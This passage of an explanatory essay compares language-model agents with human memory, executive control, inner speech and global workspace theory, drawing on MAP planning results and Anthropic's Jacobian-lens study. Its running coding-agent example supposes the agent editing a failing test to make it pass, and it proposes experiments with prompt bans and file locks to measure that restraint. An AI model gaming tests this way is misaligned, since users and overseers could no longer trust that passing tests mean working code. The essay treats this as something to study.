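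The prompt is an input to the network, but the functional reading is about the composite of model and scaffold, which includes the prompt. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that even a person's notebook can count as part of their memory. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. They count his notebook as memory because he always has it with him, consults it routinely and trusts its contents.

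By these standards, there is a strong case for counting the prompt as memory, because it is present at every call and is the network's only access to earlier steps. Hu and Lewis replaced some of Gemma's earlier answers in a 2-back task with answers that would have been right for 1-back. The more answers they replaced, the more Gemma continued with 1-back, despite its instructions. Someone who finds a false entry in their diary may remember what really happened, but Gemma had no separate memory of its answers to compare with the altered text.

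Robert Rupert, another philosopher, objected in 2004 that notebooks lack the detailed characteristics of human memory, such as interference, in which an old association makes a new one harder to learn or recall. This is a fair objection to calling a file on disk a memory in the human sense. It is weaker against a prompt together with the network that reads it, because old values in the prompt do interfere with new ones. This interference is stronger than it usually is in people, so such a memory would have its own pattern of errors.

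The notes file serves as the agent's long-term memory if the shop's scaffold loads it at the start of every task and the model relies on it, but it is closer to a reference book if the model opens it only occasionally. Researchers could test which it is by changing the note between tasks, for example to say that the discount rule is in three files, and observing whether the agent looks for a third.

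## Executive control: whether the scaffold or the model directs the work

Changing a stored note can show whether an agent relies on it, but selecting the agent's next action is a separate function. Psychologists attribute such choices in people to executive control when habit is not enough. Descriptions of language-model agents often assign this function to the scaffold, but in a typical coding agent the scaffold determines few of the choices.

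### Theories of executive control

The usual division of executive control into three components owes much to Akira Miyake and colleagues, who called them inhibition, updating (of working memory) and shifting (between tasks). They gave people nine tasks. In one, the stop-signal task, people respond as fast as they can to a stimulus but must hold back if a second signal follows. According to *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering*, a statistical model with three separate but correlated factors fitted the scores well. The results of dozens of later studies have tended to agree, though several did not show a separate factor for inhibition.

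The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a model of when people need executive control. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, explains that Norman wanted to account for slips, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and ending up at the office, while Shallice wanted to understand the odd behaviour of some people with frontal-lobe damage. In their model, well-learned habits control most actions semi-automatically. A driver on a familiar route can brake and stop at red lights almost without noticing. If an accident blocks the road, a second system, the supervisory attentional system, plans another way round. Baddeley adopted this second system as the central executive in his own theory.

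One of Baddeley's patients, RJ, had damage to both frontal lobes. In a card-sorting test that requires people to work out a rule from feedback and notice when it changes, he made 45 errors. In 43 of them, he persisted with a response that had stopped working or had never worked. When asked to list animals, he named only one, but he readily answered "kangaroo" when asked for an Australian animal that hops, so he still had the knowledge.

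*Beyond Scaling* (2026) compares language models to such patients, who can speak fluently and know many facts but fail at plans with several steps. It argues that models are "planning-fragile" because they lack a separate executive, and that engineers should build an artificial prefrontal cortex around them to break down goals, route information to working memory and choose between tools. The comparison simplifies the patients' condition. RJ, for example, also had severe amnesia and some trouble with perception, which limited what Baddeley could conclude from his case.

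The comparison also assumes that habit and supervision are in different places, but in a language model the same network can supply both. The nearest thing to a habit is a reply that training has made likely. When `test_invoice_total` fails in the shop example, one such reply might be to edit the test. Only the instruction to leave the tests alone opposes this, and it works by changing the probabilities that the network computes.

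### Three designs for the same repair

Programmers could build the shop's agent in at least three ways. In a fixed workflow, the code runs the failing test, sends the model the error and the file, applies the model's edit unless the edit changes a test, runs all the tests, and repeats this up to three times. In the minimal loop, which is the design from the original example, the model proposes every command. In a manager design, one model directs others. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* describes one with an orchestrator that breaks down the goal, a delegator that assigns tasks and collects the results, and specialised agents that do the tasks. For the shop, a manager might assign one worker to correct `pricing.py` and another to look for other copies of the discount rule.

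| Decision | Fixed workflow | Minimal loop | Manager and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The user sets it; code sets the subgoals | The user sets it; the model sets the subgoals | The user sets it; the manager model sets the workers' goals |
| Picking the next step | Code | Model | Manager model for assignments, worker models for commands |
| Noticing errors | Code, from the test results | Model, from test results in its prompt | Worker models, then the manager model when it reviews their work |
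| Blocking an action | Code rejects edits to tests | Model, unless the scaffold also protects the files | Either model can refuse; code only if it protects the files |
| Stopping | Code, when the tests pass or after three attempts | Model, by replying without a command; code at the limit on rounds | Manager model; code at the limit on rounds |

In the minimal loop, nearly every entry is the model's output. The scaffold runs commands, shortens the history when it gets too long and enforces any limits. Apart from the safety limits, none of this involves a judgement about the repair. Calling the composite a "model plus executive" therefore wrongly places executive control in the scaffold, at least in this design. The same is mostly true of the manager design, since the manager is also a language model.

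*From chat to act*, an overview of agents in medicine, describes the model as the decision engine, which interprets the situation and determines what should happen next. But it also places a "reasoning and planning module" in the orchestration layer around the model, although that module would be empty in a minimal loop.

Replacing one part and seeing which decisions change can help locate control. Changing the model in the fixed workflow might change the edit, but it would not change the order of steps. In the minimal loop, the same change might affect everything, from the first file the model opened to when it stopped. Rewriting the loop's code while keeping the same model, prompt and tools would probably leave the repair much as before.

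The scaffold can still strongly affect the outcome. A file lock prevents edits to the tests whatever the model outputs, though it doesn't choose what the model does instead. Some older architectures went further and gave a separate process authority over the reasoning itself. Fan and Lan describe one, MIDCA, in which a higher-level cycle reads the record of the agent's reasoning, diagnoses what went wrong and changes the method in use. A minimal loop has no such process, so the model may write that its approach isn't working, but nothing requires it to check.

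### The homunculus problem

Moving the executive into the model doesn't explain how the executive works. A theory that attributes every intelligent choice to a central executive relies on a homunculus, an inner agent whose own intelligence needs explaining. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a paper on bodily movement, defines the problem as explaining an ability by positing an internal agent that already has it. A theory of reaching that includes an inner "planner" to compute the best path has the same problem.

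Baddeley admits that his central executive was a homunculus. He thinks this is acceptable as long as theorists treat it as a reminder of something unexplained and later try to explain it. His plan was to list the executive's functions, such as focusing, dividing and switching attention, and explain each one until the homunculus was no longer needed. Dividing attention proved a good function to study. People with Alzheimer's disease did much worse than others when they had to follow a moving target and repeat digits at the same time, even though the researchers had matched each task's difficulty to the person's ability. Switching was less promising, and Baddeley now suspects that people have several ways of doing it.

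The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a general version of this strategy in 1978, in a passage he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008). A programmer divides an intelligent system into parts with simpler jobs, and keeps dividing those until each part does something so simple, such as picking the larger of two numbers, that it "can be replaced by a machine". Dennett still thinks this is basically right, but he regrets having compared the parts to a committee, because brain cells now seem to him more like competitors for energy and influence than like clerks with clear reporting lines.

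Monsell and Driver (2000), in *Control of cognitive processes*, urged psychologists to break the executive into simpler processes: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, complained that many researchers had only replaced one homunculus with several. Saying that someone stopped an action through "response inhibition", for example, redescribes the success without explaining it.

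Verbruggen and colleagues propose three simpler processes instead: detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. In their account of selection, evidence for each possible action builds up until one reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, with a steady rate,

time to threshold = (threshold − starting level) / rate.

Suppose someone choosing between a carrot and crisps picks whichever option first reaches 100 units of evidence. If evidence for the carrot grows by 250 units a second and evidence for the crisps by 200, both from zero, the person picks the carrot after 0.4 seconds, because the crisps would take 0.5. If habit gives the crisps a head start of 40 units, they reach the threshold first, in 0.3 seconds. A rule such as "eat healthily" could then raise the carrot's rate to 400, so that it reaches the threshold in 0.25 seconds. The rule would control the choice by changing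 this rate, without a separate controller watching and deciding.

An instruction in a prompt may work in a loosely similar way, by making some continuations more likely than others. But a language model doesn't accumulate evidence to a threshold for each token, and nobody can yet describe its computation in such simple terms.

### The Modular Agentic Planner

In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tried to build executive control from six modules. Each module in their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. They compared five of the modules to regions of the prefrontal cortex.

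| Module | Job | Region it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes actions | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules, with reasons | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the state after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Judges whether the agent has reached a goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

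*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* was motivated by the finding that models could often perform each of these functions when tested on it alone, but struggled to coordinate them to reach a goal. For example, they would propose walking between two rooms with no door between them, then correctly call that route impossible when asked about it separately. This is a little like RJ and the kangaroo, though similar failures can have very different causes.

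One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks of different sizes between pegs. To make it less familiar to the model, Mondal and colleagues replaced the disks with numbers and the pegs with lists. If list A contains 0, 1, 2 and lists B and C are empty, the goal might be to move all three numbers to C in the same order. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list where every number is smaller.

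The TaskDecomposer might set the subgoal of getting 0 into C and the other two numbers into B. The Actor proposes two moves, perhaps 2 to C and 1 to B. The Monitor rejects the move of 1, because 2 comes after it, and the Actor proposes 2 to B instead. The Predictor works out the result of each move, and the modules repeat the process one step further ahead. Moving 2 to C and then 1 to B leaves two moves to the subgoal, while moving 2 to B and then 1 to C leaves four. If the Evaluator estimates these distances correctly, the program selects 2 to C. It keeps selecting moves this way until the Orchestrator judges that the subgoal is met, and then does the same for the final goal.

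In MAP, ordinary code fixes the order of the calls and selects the move with the best estimate. The model makes all the judgements, including when to stop. MAP is therefore closer to a fixed workflow than to a minimal loop, but its code would be useless with a model that couldn't recognise a legal move.

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with five other ways of using GPT-4: a plain request, worked examples, examples with intermediate reasoning, a debate between several copies of the model, and Tree of Thoughts. The figures are percentages of problems solved, except in the column on invalid moves.

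| Method | Tower of Hanoi, three disks | Invalid moves in that puzzle | Four-step route through rooms | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11 | 30 | 20 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Worked examples | 46 | 12 | 42 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Examples with reasoning | 42 | 22 | 47 | 17 | 10.6 |
| Debate | 25 | 24 | 39 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 6 | 14 | 50 | – | – |
| MAP | 74 | 0 | 95 | 24 | 27.4 |

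MAP also solved 24 per cent of four-disk puzzles, although its examples covered only three disks. No other method solved more than 5 per cent. On StrategyQA, a set of questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, MAP scored 87.7 per cent, slightly more than the 84.7 per cent for prompting with examples that included reasoning.

Some of the advantage on the Tower of Hanoi may have come from a hint, since the TaskDecomposer's instructions included a standard strategy for the puzzle. When Mondal and colleagues gave the same strategy to the method with reasoning, its score rose from 42 to 50 per cent, still well short of MAP's 74. MAP's extra computation, about 43 model calls per puzzle, may also have helped. More calls alone are not enough, though, because the debate and Tree of Thoughts methods also used many and did badly.

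Removing one component at a time gives better evidence about which parts matter.

| Version | Tower of Hanoi solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MAP | 74% | 0% |
| Without TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Without the Monitor, almost a third of the moves broke the rules. The Monitor was the same model, so the model evidently had the knowledge to reject these moves but didn't reliably use it when proposing them. With only 24 puzzles, each accounts for about four percentage points, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful despite the small sample.

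### One model in several roles

MAP does not seem to meet Dennett's standard that each component be less clever than the whole system. Its planner, monitor and judge are all GPT-4, so each is as clever as the whole. The same is true of any scaffold that prompts a model to plan and then prompts it again to criticise the plan.

Each module does have a simpler job, even if it is no simpler itself. Checking a move in the number puzzle takes two comparisons, so a programmer could replace the Monitor with a few lines of code. In Monsell and Driver's terms, the Monitor does an idiot's work. A short program could also list the legal moves and count how many remain to the goal, which would leave no language model in the system. This works only because the puzzle has a few exact rules. The module that checks the reasoning about Aristotle's laptop would be harder to replace, so whether a system can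 do without a homunculus depends on the task as well as the architecture.

Mondal and colleagues examined one run in which MAP failed six of the 24 puzzles and found no mistakes by the Monitor, Predictor or Orchestrator. In all six failures MAP made moves that brought no progress, and in five it went round in a loop. Either the Actor had not proposed a useful move or the Evaluator had not preferred it, and in two cases the TaskDecomposer had also set a bad subgoal. Most of the difficulty was therefore still in choosing what to try and recognising what was promising, which are the parts of planning that a theory of executive control most needs to explain.

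The philosopher Carrie Figdor doubts that the parts have to be less clever than the whole. She points out in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that scientists often attribute the same ability to a thing and to its parts. Planets rotate and so do atomic nuclei, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Such an explanation is incomplete if we don't understand rotation or vibration, but it isn't circular. She thinks a mathematical model for determining when something really has a psychological ability removes more of the mystery than an explanation in terms of increasingly stupid parts.

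This seems right about MAP. The experiment explains why a separate check prevents invalid moves, even though the checker has all the planner's abilities. It doesn't explain how GPT-4 recognises an invalid move, and we can't find that out by rearranging the calls.

### The same model under different scaffolds

If the scaffold contributes control, then giving it more of the control should change what the same model achieves. Several experiments allow this comparison. One uses the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner reports the result for a version of Tree of Thoughts that considered five partial solutions at a time.

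| Model and task | With less control by the scaffold | With more control by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Tower of Hanoi | 11%, plain request | 74%, MAP |
| Llama 3 70B, Tower of Hanoi | 19%, plain request | 50%, MAP |
| GPT-4, Game of 24 | 7.3%, plain request | 74%, Tree of Thoughts |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, travel planning | 0.7%, best prompting methods | About 4%, external critics |
| Qwen3-32B, Hangman | 12%, the model chooses when to update its private text | 92%, the scaffold requires an update every turn |

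The Hangman result from Baldelli and colleagues isolates control best, because the only change was whether the model or the code determined when to update the private text. Updating is one of Miyake's three executive functions. On the Tower of Hanoi, replacing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 while keeping MAP's code the same raised the score from 50 to 74 per cent. Llama 3 70B with MAP slightly outperformed GPT-4 with worked examples, so for these models a better scaffold could make up for a weaker model.

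The same scaffold doesn't help equally on every task. Tree of Thoughts, which is very effective in the Game of 24, averaged 6 per cent on the Tower of Hanoi, and 25 per cent when only its best plan for each puzzle was counted. Its evaluator has to assess both whether a step is legal and whether it is promising, while MAP uses separate modules for these.

Newer models need less of this help. Without a scaffold, o1-preview solved nearly twice the share of Mystery Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 solved with MAP. A newer Claude likewise no longer needed the context resets that Anthropic's engineers had built for its predecessor. A gain from scaffolding measured on one model may therefore disappear with the next release, and the GPT-4 results don't show that language models in general need an external executive. But the Hangman result is a reason not to conclude that newer models can always do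 without one, because Qwen3-32B can reason at length and still did badly when it had to time its own updates.

### What tests of executive function measure

Psychologists study inhibition with the Stroop task of naming the ink colour of a mismatched colour word, and shifting by having people alternate between, say, naming a shape and naming its colour. Both tests usually compare response times:

interference = time when word and ink differ − time when they match

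switch cost = time after a change of task − time after a repeat

Response times are hard to use as a measure for a language model, because it takes about as long to compute a token for a conflicting item as for a matching one. Researchers instead have to compare accuracy, the probability of the right answer or, in a reasoning model, the number of tokens it writes before answering.

A switch cost is also weaker evidence of an executive than it looks, even in people. Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020), in *Erasing the Homunculus as an Ongoing Mission*, defend a computer model that simulates task switching by storing and retrieving memories of earlier trials. They accept that cognitive control has a role in switching, but argue that some well-known effects are not a good measure of it. Longman (2020), in *A Small Platoon of Idiots Have Been Allowed to Flourish*, agrees that their model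 accounts for many results without an executive, but doubts that it can easily explain his own findings on where people look when they switch tasks. So if a language model answered more slowly or less accurately after switching tasks, interference from earlier text in the prompt might be enough to explain it.

Results from memory experiments support the same conclusion. Gemma's drift from 2-back to 1-back looks like a failure to keep a goal active, and the models that kept giving outdated values when told to forget them seem to show poor inhibition. Both could equally result from earlier text influencing later predictions, so there may be little difference between a failure of memory and a failure of control in a transformer.

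Two of MAP's tests come closer to measuring shifting. After solving a route through a set of rooms, the model was told either that one door had locked and another had opened, or that the rewards in two rooms had changed. When the doors changed, MAP solved 85 per cent of the problems, compared with 69 per cent for prompting with examples that included reasoning. When the rewards changed, MAP solved 48 per cent and the prompting method solved 54 per cent. Each test had only 13 problems, so a difference of six points is less than one problem. The Monitor could reject a route through a locked door but had no rule against heading for the previous reward, which may be why the modules helped more when the doors changed.

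A more useful test of inhibition in agents would involve something they might do wrong. Researchers could give the shop's agent a hundred repairs in which editing a test is the easiest way to make it pass. In one condition the prompt would forbid editing tests, in another the scaffold would also lock the test files, and a third would have neither restriction. Comparing the number of attempted edits in each condition would show how much of the restraint comes from the model, because a lock blocks an edit without preventing the model from attempting it.

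### The language model as inner speech

Buckner proposes using a language model as a model of one human faculty, language, within a larger system of perception, memory, imagination and action, rather than as a general intelligence that needs an executive. It would serve as inner speech, the silent talk people use to remind themselves of a goal or work through a problem. This reverses the usual roles, because the language model would coordinate the other components while they did much of the thinking.

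The idea comes from a disagreement between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky about why young children talk to themselves. Piaget thought it was an immature attempt at conversation that children grow out of. Vygotsky thought it helped them direct their own actions and later became silent. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace is using words to keep the steps in order. Adults seem to do something similar. People found it harder to reorient themselves in a room by combining its shape with other cues, such as the colour of a wall, when experimenters had them repeat sentences aloud or under their breath. Baddeley also found, to his surprise, that the phonological loop contributed more to task switching than the central executive did.

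Buckner's clearest example is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One program describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a person can add comments. All of this goes into a single prompt, which the language model uses to produce the next instruction. When told to put the blocks in bowls of a different colour, the model wrote out a goal for each block and then went through the goals one at a time. When the robot failed to lift a block and feedback indicated that the block was too heavy, the model suggested finding a lighter one.

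This fits the shop's minimal loop better than the "model plus executive" picture does. The test runner reports success or failure in text, as the robot's detector does, and the model's output determines what every other component does next. In other agents, the model also supplies the goal. Buckner describes a system by Cédric Colas and colleagues that explores a simulated kitchen, invents tasks such as cooking two orange ingredients, and writes its own tests for success. For that system, the first row of the table of designs would also change, since no user sets the goal.

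The comparison with inner speech has two problems. First, people vary greatly in how much inner speech they report, and some report almost none. In one study that Buckner cites, people with less inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but were not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Inner speech therefore seems to be one means of control among several, and Buckner prefers a pluralist view. Second, speech can coordinate only if there are other systems to coordinate. A household robot has separate systems for vision and movement, whereas the shop's agent has a file reader and a test runner, neither of which does any reasoning, so the model has to do the reasoning as well as produce the speech.

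It also isn't certain that the words coordinate the work. Buckner describes experiments in which researchers trained small models to write rows of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks that the models couldn't solve when they answered at once, they reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy with the dots. The extra tokens apparently allowed the network to do more computation, regardless of what they meant. The meaning does matter in a robot's instruction to pick up the yellow block, because another program has to read it and act on it. But when a coding agent writes a few words about the discount rule before its edit, the edit might depend on what the words mean, on the additional computation, or on both. Researchers could test this by replacing the words with dots, or with a false statement about the rule, and seeing whether the edit changes.

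## Global workspace: in the agent's scaffold or inside the model

Some information in the brain serves a single process, such as balance, while other information is available for speech, reasoning and action at once. Global workspace theory attributes the difference to a shared store that many processes can read. Some philosophers and engineers look for such a store in an agent's scaffold, or propose building one there. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for one inside the language model, and their results bear on how much the scaffold has to supply.

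### The theory and its four conditions

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He held that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work quickly and in parallel but largely in isolation. The global workspace connects them. All the processors can use any information that enters it, so someone who consciously sees a coffee cup can name it, reach for it or wonder whose it is.

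The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory that specifies how the brain might do this. They describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of three invited replies to the Anthropic study. In their version, the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that reach across the cortex. Information enters it through ignition, in which brain activity suddenly grows and spreads to many regions. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, the activity it caused either ignites in this way or dies away. If the picture is at the threshold of visibility, the same person may show either response on different trials.

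Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who wrote another of the replies, characterise the theory by four conditions:

1. Modules: the system has several specialised parts that can do sophisticated work in parallel.
2. Bottleneck: these parts feed a workspace of limited capacity, so they have to compete for space in it.
3. Broadcast: whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules.
4. Selection: the current contents of the workspace affect what enters next, which allows the system to use one module after another in a complex task.

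Much of the evidence for the bottleneck comes from experiments in which two things compete for attention. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see one and then the other, rather than both at once. People who are concentrating on a task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

All four conditions concern what information can influence, not what anything feels like. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995. A mental state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block worried that scientists who relied on people's reports were measuring access while claiming to explain experience, since a person might feel something and forget it before they could report it. Dehaene and Naccache think that explaining access in enough detail will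 leave no separate puzzle about experience. Butlin and his co-authors leave that open. Most researchers agree that software could in principle have access consciousness, so experiments on a language model can provide evidence about access even if they settle nothing about experience.

### The argument that agents almost have a workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that if global workspace theory is true, engineers could easily build a language-model agent that has experiences. Their reasoning is roughly this:

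1. Consciousness is a kind of information processing, so any system that processes information in the right way is conscious.
2. Global workspace theory correctly describes that kind of processing.
3. According to the theory, a system is conscious if it has parallel modules, competition between them for entry to a workspace, a workspace that maintains its contents and makes them more coherent, and broadcast back to enough of the modules. Both the modules and the current state of the workspace must influence the competition.
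4. Existing agents have some of these features, and a simple redesign would supply the rest.
5. The redesigned agent would therefore be phenomenally conscious.

The third premise is less demanding than Butlin's list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't require a workspace of fixed size, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not stop being conscious. They don't require broadcast to every module either, because adding a module that only sends information would not end anyone's experience. These thought experiments give some reason to think that the stricter conditions are unnecessary, but they can't show that the remaining conditions are enough, because the imagined person still has a human brain and anything else consciousness might require. The claim that the remaining conditions are enough therefore rests on the second premise.

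For the fourth premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine the characters in the simulated town of *Generative Agents*. They treat the memory stream, a single list of a character's observations, beliefs and plans, as the candidate workspace. It connects perception with action, and the characters draw general conclusions from its contents. But the characters have no clearly separate modules, and everything they observe goes into the list, so nothing has to compete for entry.

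The redesign divides the list into a perception module, a belief module, and a module for desires and plans. The modules rate their own items in parallel. A competition function then selects the 10 most salient observations and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, relevance and recency. Only these 50 items can enter the central workspace, which forms plans, chooses actions and sends results back to the belief and planning modules. Another function could discard old items that no longer score well.

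The table compares both designs with the minimal loop in the shop example.

| Feature | *Generative Agents* | Redesigned agent | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Doubtful: one list holds everything | Perception, beliefs, desires and plans | No: the file reader and test runner do no reasoning |
| Competition for entry | No, though retrieval limits what the model reads | Yes: 50 places | No: every result enters the prompt |
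| Work on the contents | Yes: conclusions and plans | Yes | Yes: reasoning and summaries |
| Broadcast to modules | Unclear without separate modules | Yes, to two of the three | No: the model is the only reader |

If engineers rebuilt the shop's agent on this plan, the perception module would rate each line of the long test log, and the failure of `test_invoice_total` would probably enter the workspace. The belief that the discount rule is in two files and the instruction to leave the tests alone would have to compete with everything else the agent had stored. If the instruction were not selected, it would not influence the next edit, so the bottleneck that makes the agent selective would also give it a new way to forget something important.

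The redesign is also slightly underspecified. The competition function rates relevance to the agent's current situation. The third premise requires the workspace to influence what enters next, which happens if the scaffold reads that situation from the workspace but not if it uses only the latest observation. A programmer could easily make the scaffold read it from the workspace.

### Separate modules and shared text

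Every module in the redesigned agent could be a call to the same language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes no difference, because what matters is how the scaffold uses the model's processing. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), however, in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, don't count repeated calls to one model under different prompts as separate modules unless the roles are distinct, for example because each has its own stored state or its own effects on the system. The redesigned agent would probably meet this standard because each module has its own store, whereas a scaffold that sent the same transcript to a "planner" and then to a "critic" probably would not.

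The benefit of a workspace is less clear when all the modules use the same language. In Baars's theory, the brain needs a workspace because its specialised processors can't directly read one another's output. The modules of a language-model agent all read and write ordinary text, so the planning module could read the perception module's file directly. The agent could therefore work without a workspace, and the bottleneck would exist only because engineers had added it. It might still be useful, given how much old values in a long prompt interfere with new ones.

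Tait and colleagues suggest testing whether a workspace contributes to an agent's abilities by disabling the shared store or the process that selects its contents. If the workspace does contribute, several different abilities should fail in characteristic ways, while the modules should still be able to produce candidates. A diagram of the architecture can't show whether this happens. Tait and colleagues also warn that apparent selectivity may come from people, who choose the documents an agent can search and define what counts as relevant. The ten places reserved for observations are a small example, because the designers, rather than the agent, decided how much attention perception gets.

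### Doubts about the theory

Passing all these tests would show that an agent is conscious only if the theory is true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, doubts that anyone can know whether it is. People may have experiences outside the workspace, such as a constant faint feeling of their feet in their shoes. This is hard to test because checking for the feeling might create it, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. The workspace may also contain things that are unconscious. For example, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues could influence everything they say in a talk without being on their mind from moment to moment.

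Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the theory would have to hold for every possible conscious system, while the evidence comes from people and some animals. An octopus does much of its processing in different parts of its body and may never bring it together in one centre. If we already accept the theory, we can conclude that the poorly integrated processes are unconscious, but otherwise we have no obvious way to find out whether they are.

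Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this objection, along with the related worry that a network of about ten neurons could satisfy their conditions. They reply that critics should say what condition is missing. They consider three candidates, thought, agency and a point of view, and argue that language-model agents either have these already or could easily acquire them. This is a reasonable reply to someone who is certain that agents are not conscious, but it is less effective against someone who is unsure. As Butlin and colleagues point out, one can reasonably suspect that a condition is missing without knowing what it is.

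### Agents designed as workspaces

These doubts concern experience and don't count against using a workspace as an engineering plan. Programmers have built systems this way since the 1990s. CMattie, for example, scheduled university seminars by exchanging messages with people in ordinary language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these early systems are too simple to tell us much.

Tait and colleagues assessed five designs that combine language models with a workspace: the Unified Mind Model, Sibyl, MAGUS, CogniPair and the redesigned agent of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. They looked for six markers, including a shared state, limited capacity, and selection that depends on a goal. The five designs matched the markers much better than the bare models GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for which the evidence was at most partial.

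That is unsurprising, since the designers deliberately included a shared state and a means of selection. Fan and Lan were less generous, since competition for a small shared workspace is one of the combinations they did not find. The two assessments may differ because they cover different systems, or because Tait and colleagues credit documented structure, whereas Fan and Lan give their higher scores only when a mechanism takes effect automatically.

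### The Jacobian lens

The rating of bare models dates from January 2026. Later that year, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reported evidence from inside Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token. In the middle layers, the numbers hold intermediate results that people can't read directly.

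Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool for reading some of this content, which they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a tiny change to the activation in a middle layer would affect the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They then average these effects over a thousand texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(last layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

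Here *h* is an activation, and the derivative describes how much each number in the last layer changes when each number in layer *l* changes slightly. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and then applying the model's final steps gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, whether next or later.

The same internal state can have different effects in different texts. A state that represents a spider might make "eight" more likely in one text and "web" in another. Averaging removes most of these local effects and leaves the word that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce.

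The lens associates each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary with a direction, which is a pattern in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the content that a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can express together. J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next token.

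The J-space holds fewer than 25 unrelated ideas at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read were present at any time across all the layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all of them appeared early, including many it had not yet reached. After the list switched to colours, the colours soon replaced the animals.

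The contents also respond to instructions. Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output. This need not conflict with the games in which models failed to keep a secret number or word, because those games tested memory from one reply to the next. Here the calculation was still in the prompt, so the model could have recalculated it at every token.

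### Swapping one concept for another

The lens might show words that play no part in the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the contents. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model had to identify the animal before it could answer, and "spider" appeared in the lens even though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

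The exchange changes only the amounts of the two patterns, so most of the activation stays the same. If the activation contains 5 units of the spider pattern and 0.5 of the ant pattern, it will contain 0.5 of spider and 5 of ant afterward.

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. They counted a swap as successful if the model's most likely answer changed to the one that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

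In Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the spider pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "eight", swapping it would change the answer directly, and both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the model's representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then divided it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change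 from spreading to the J-space.

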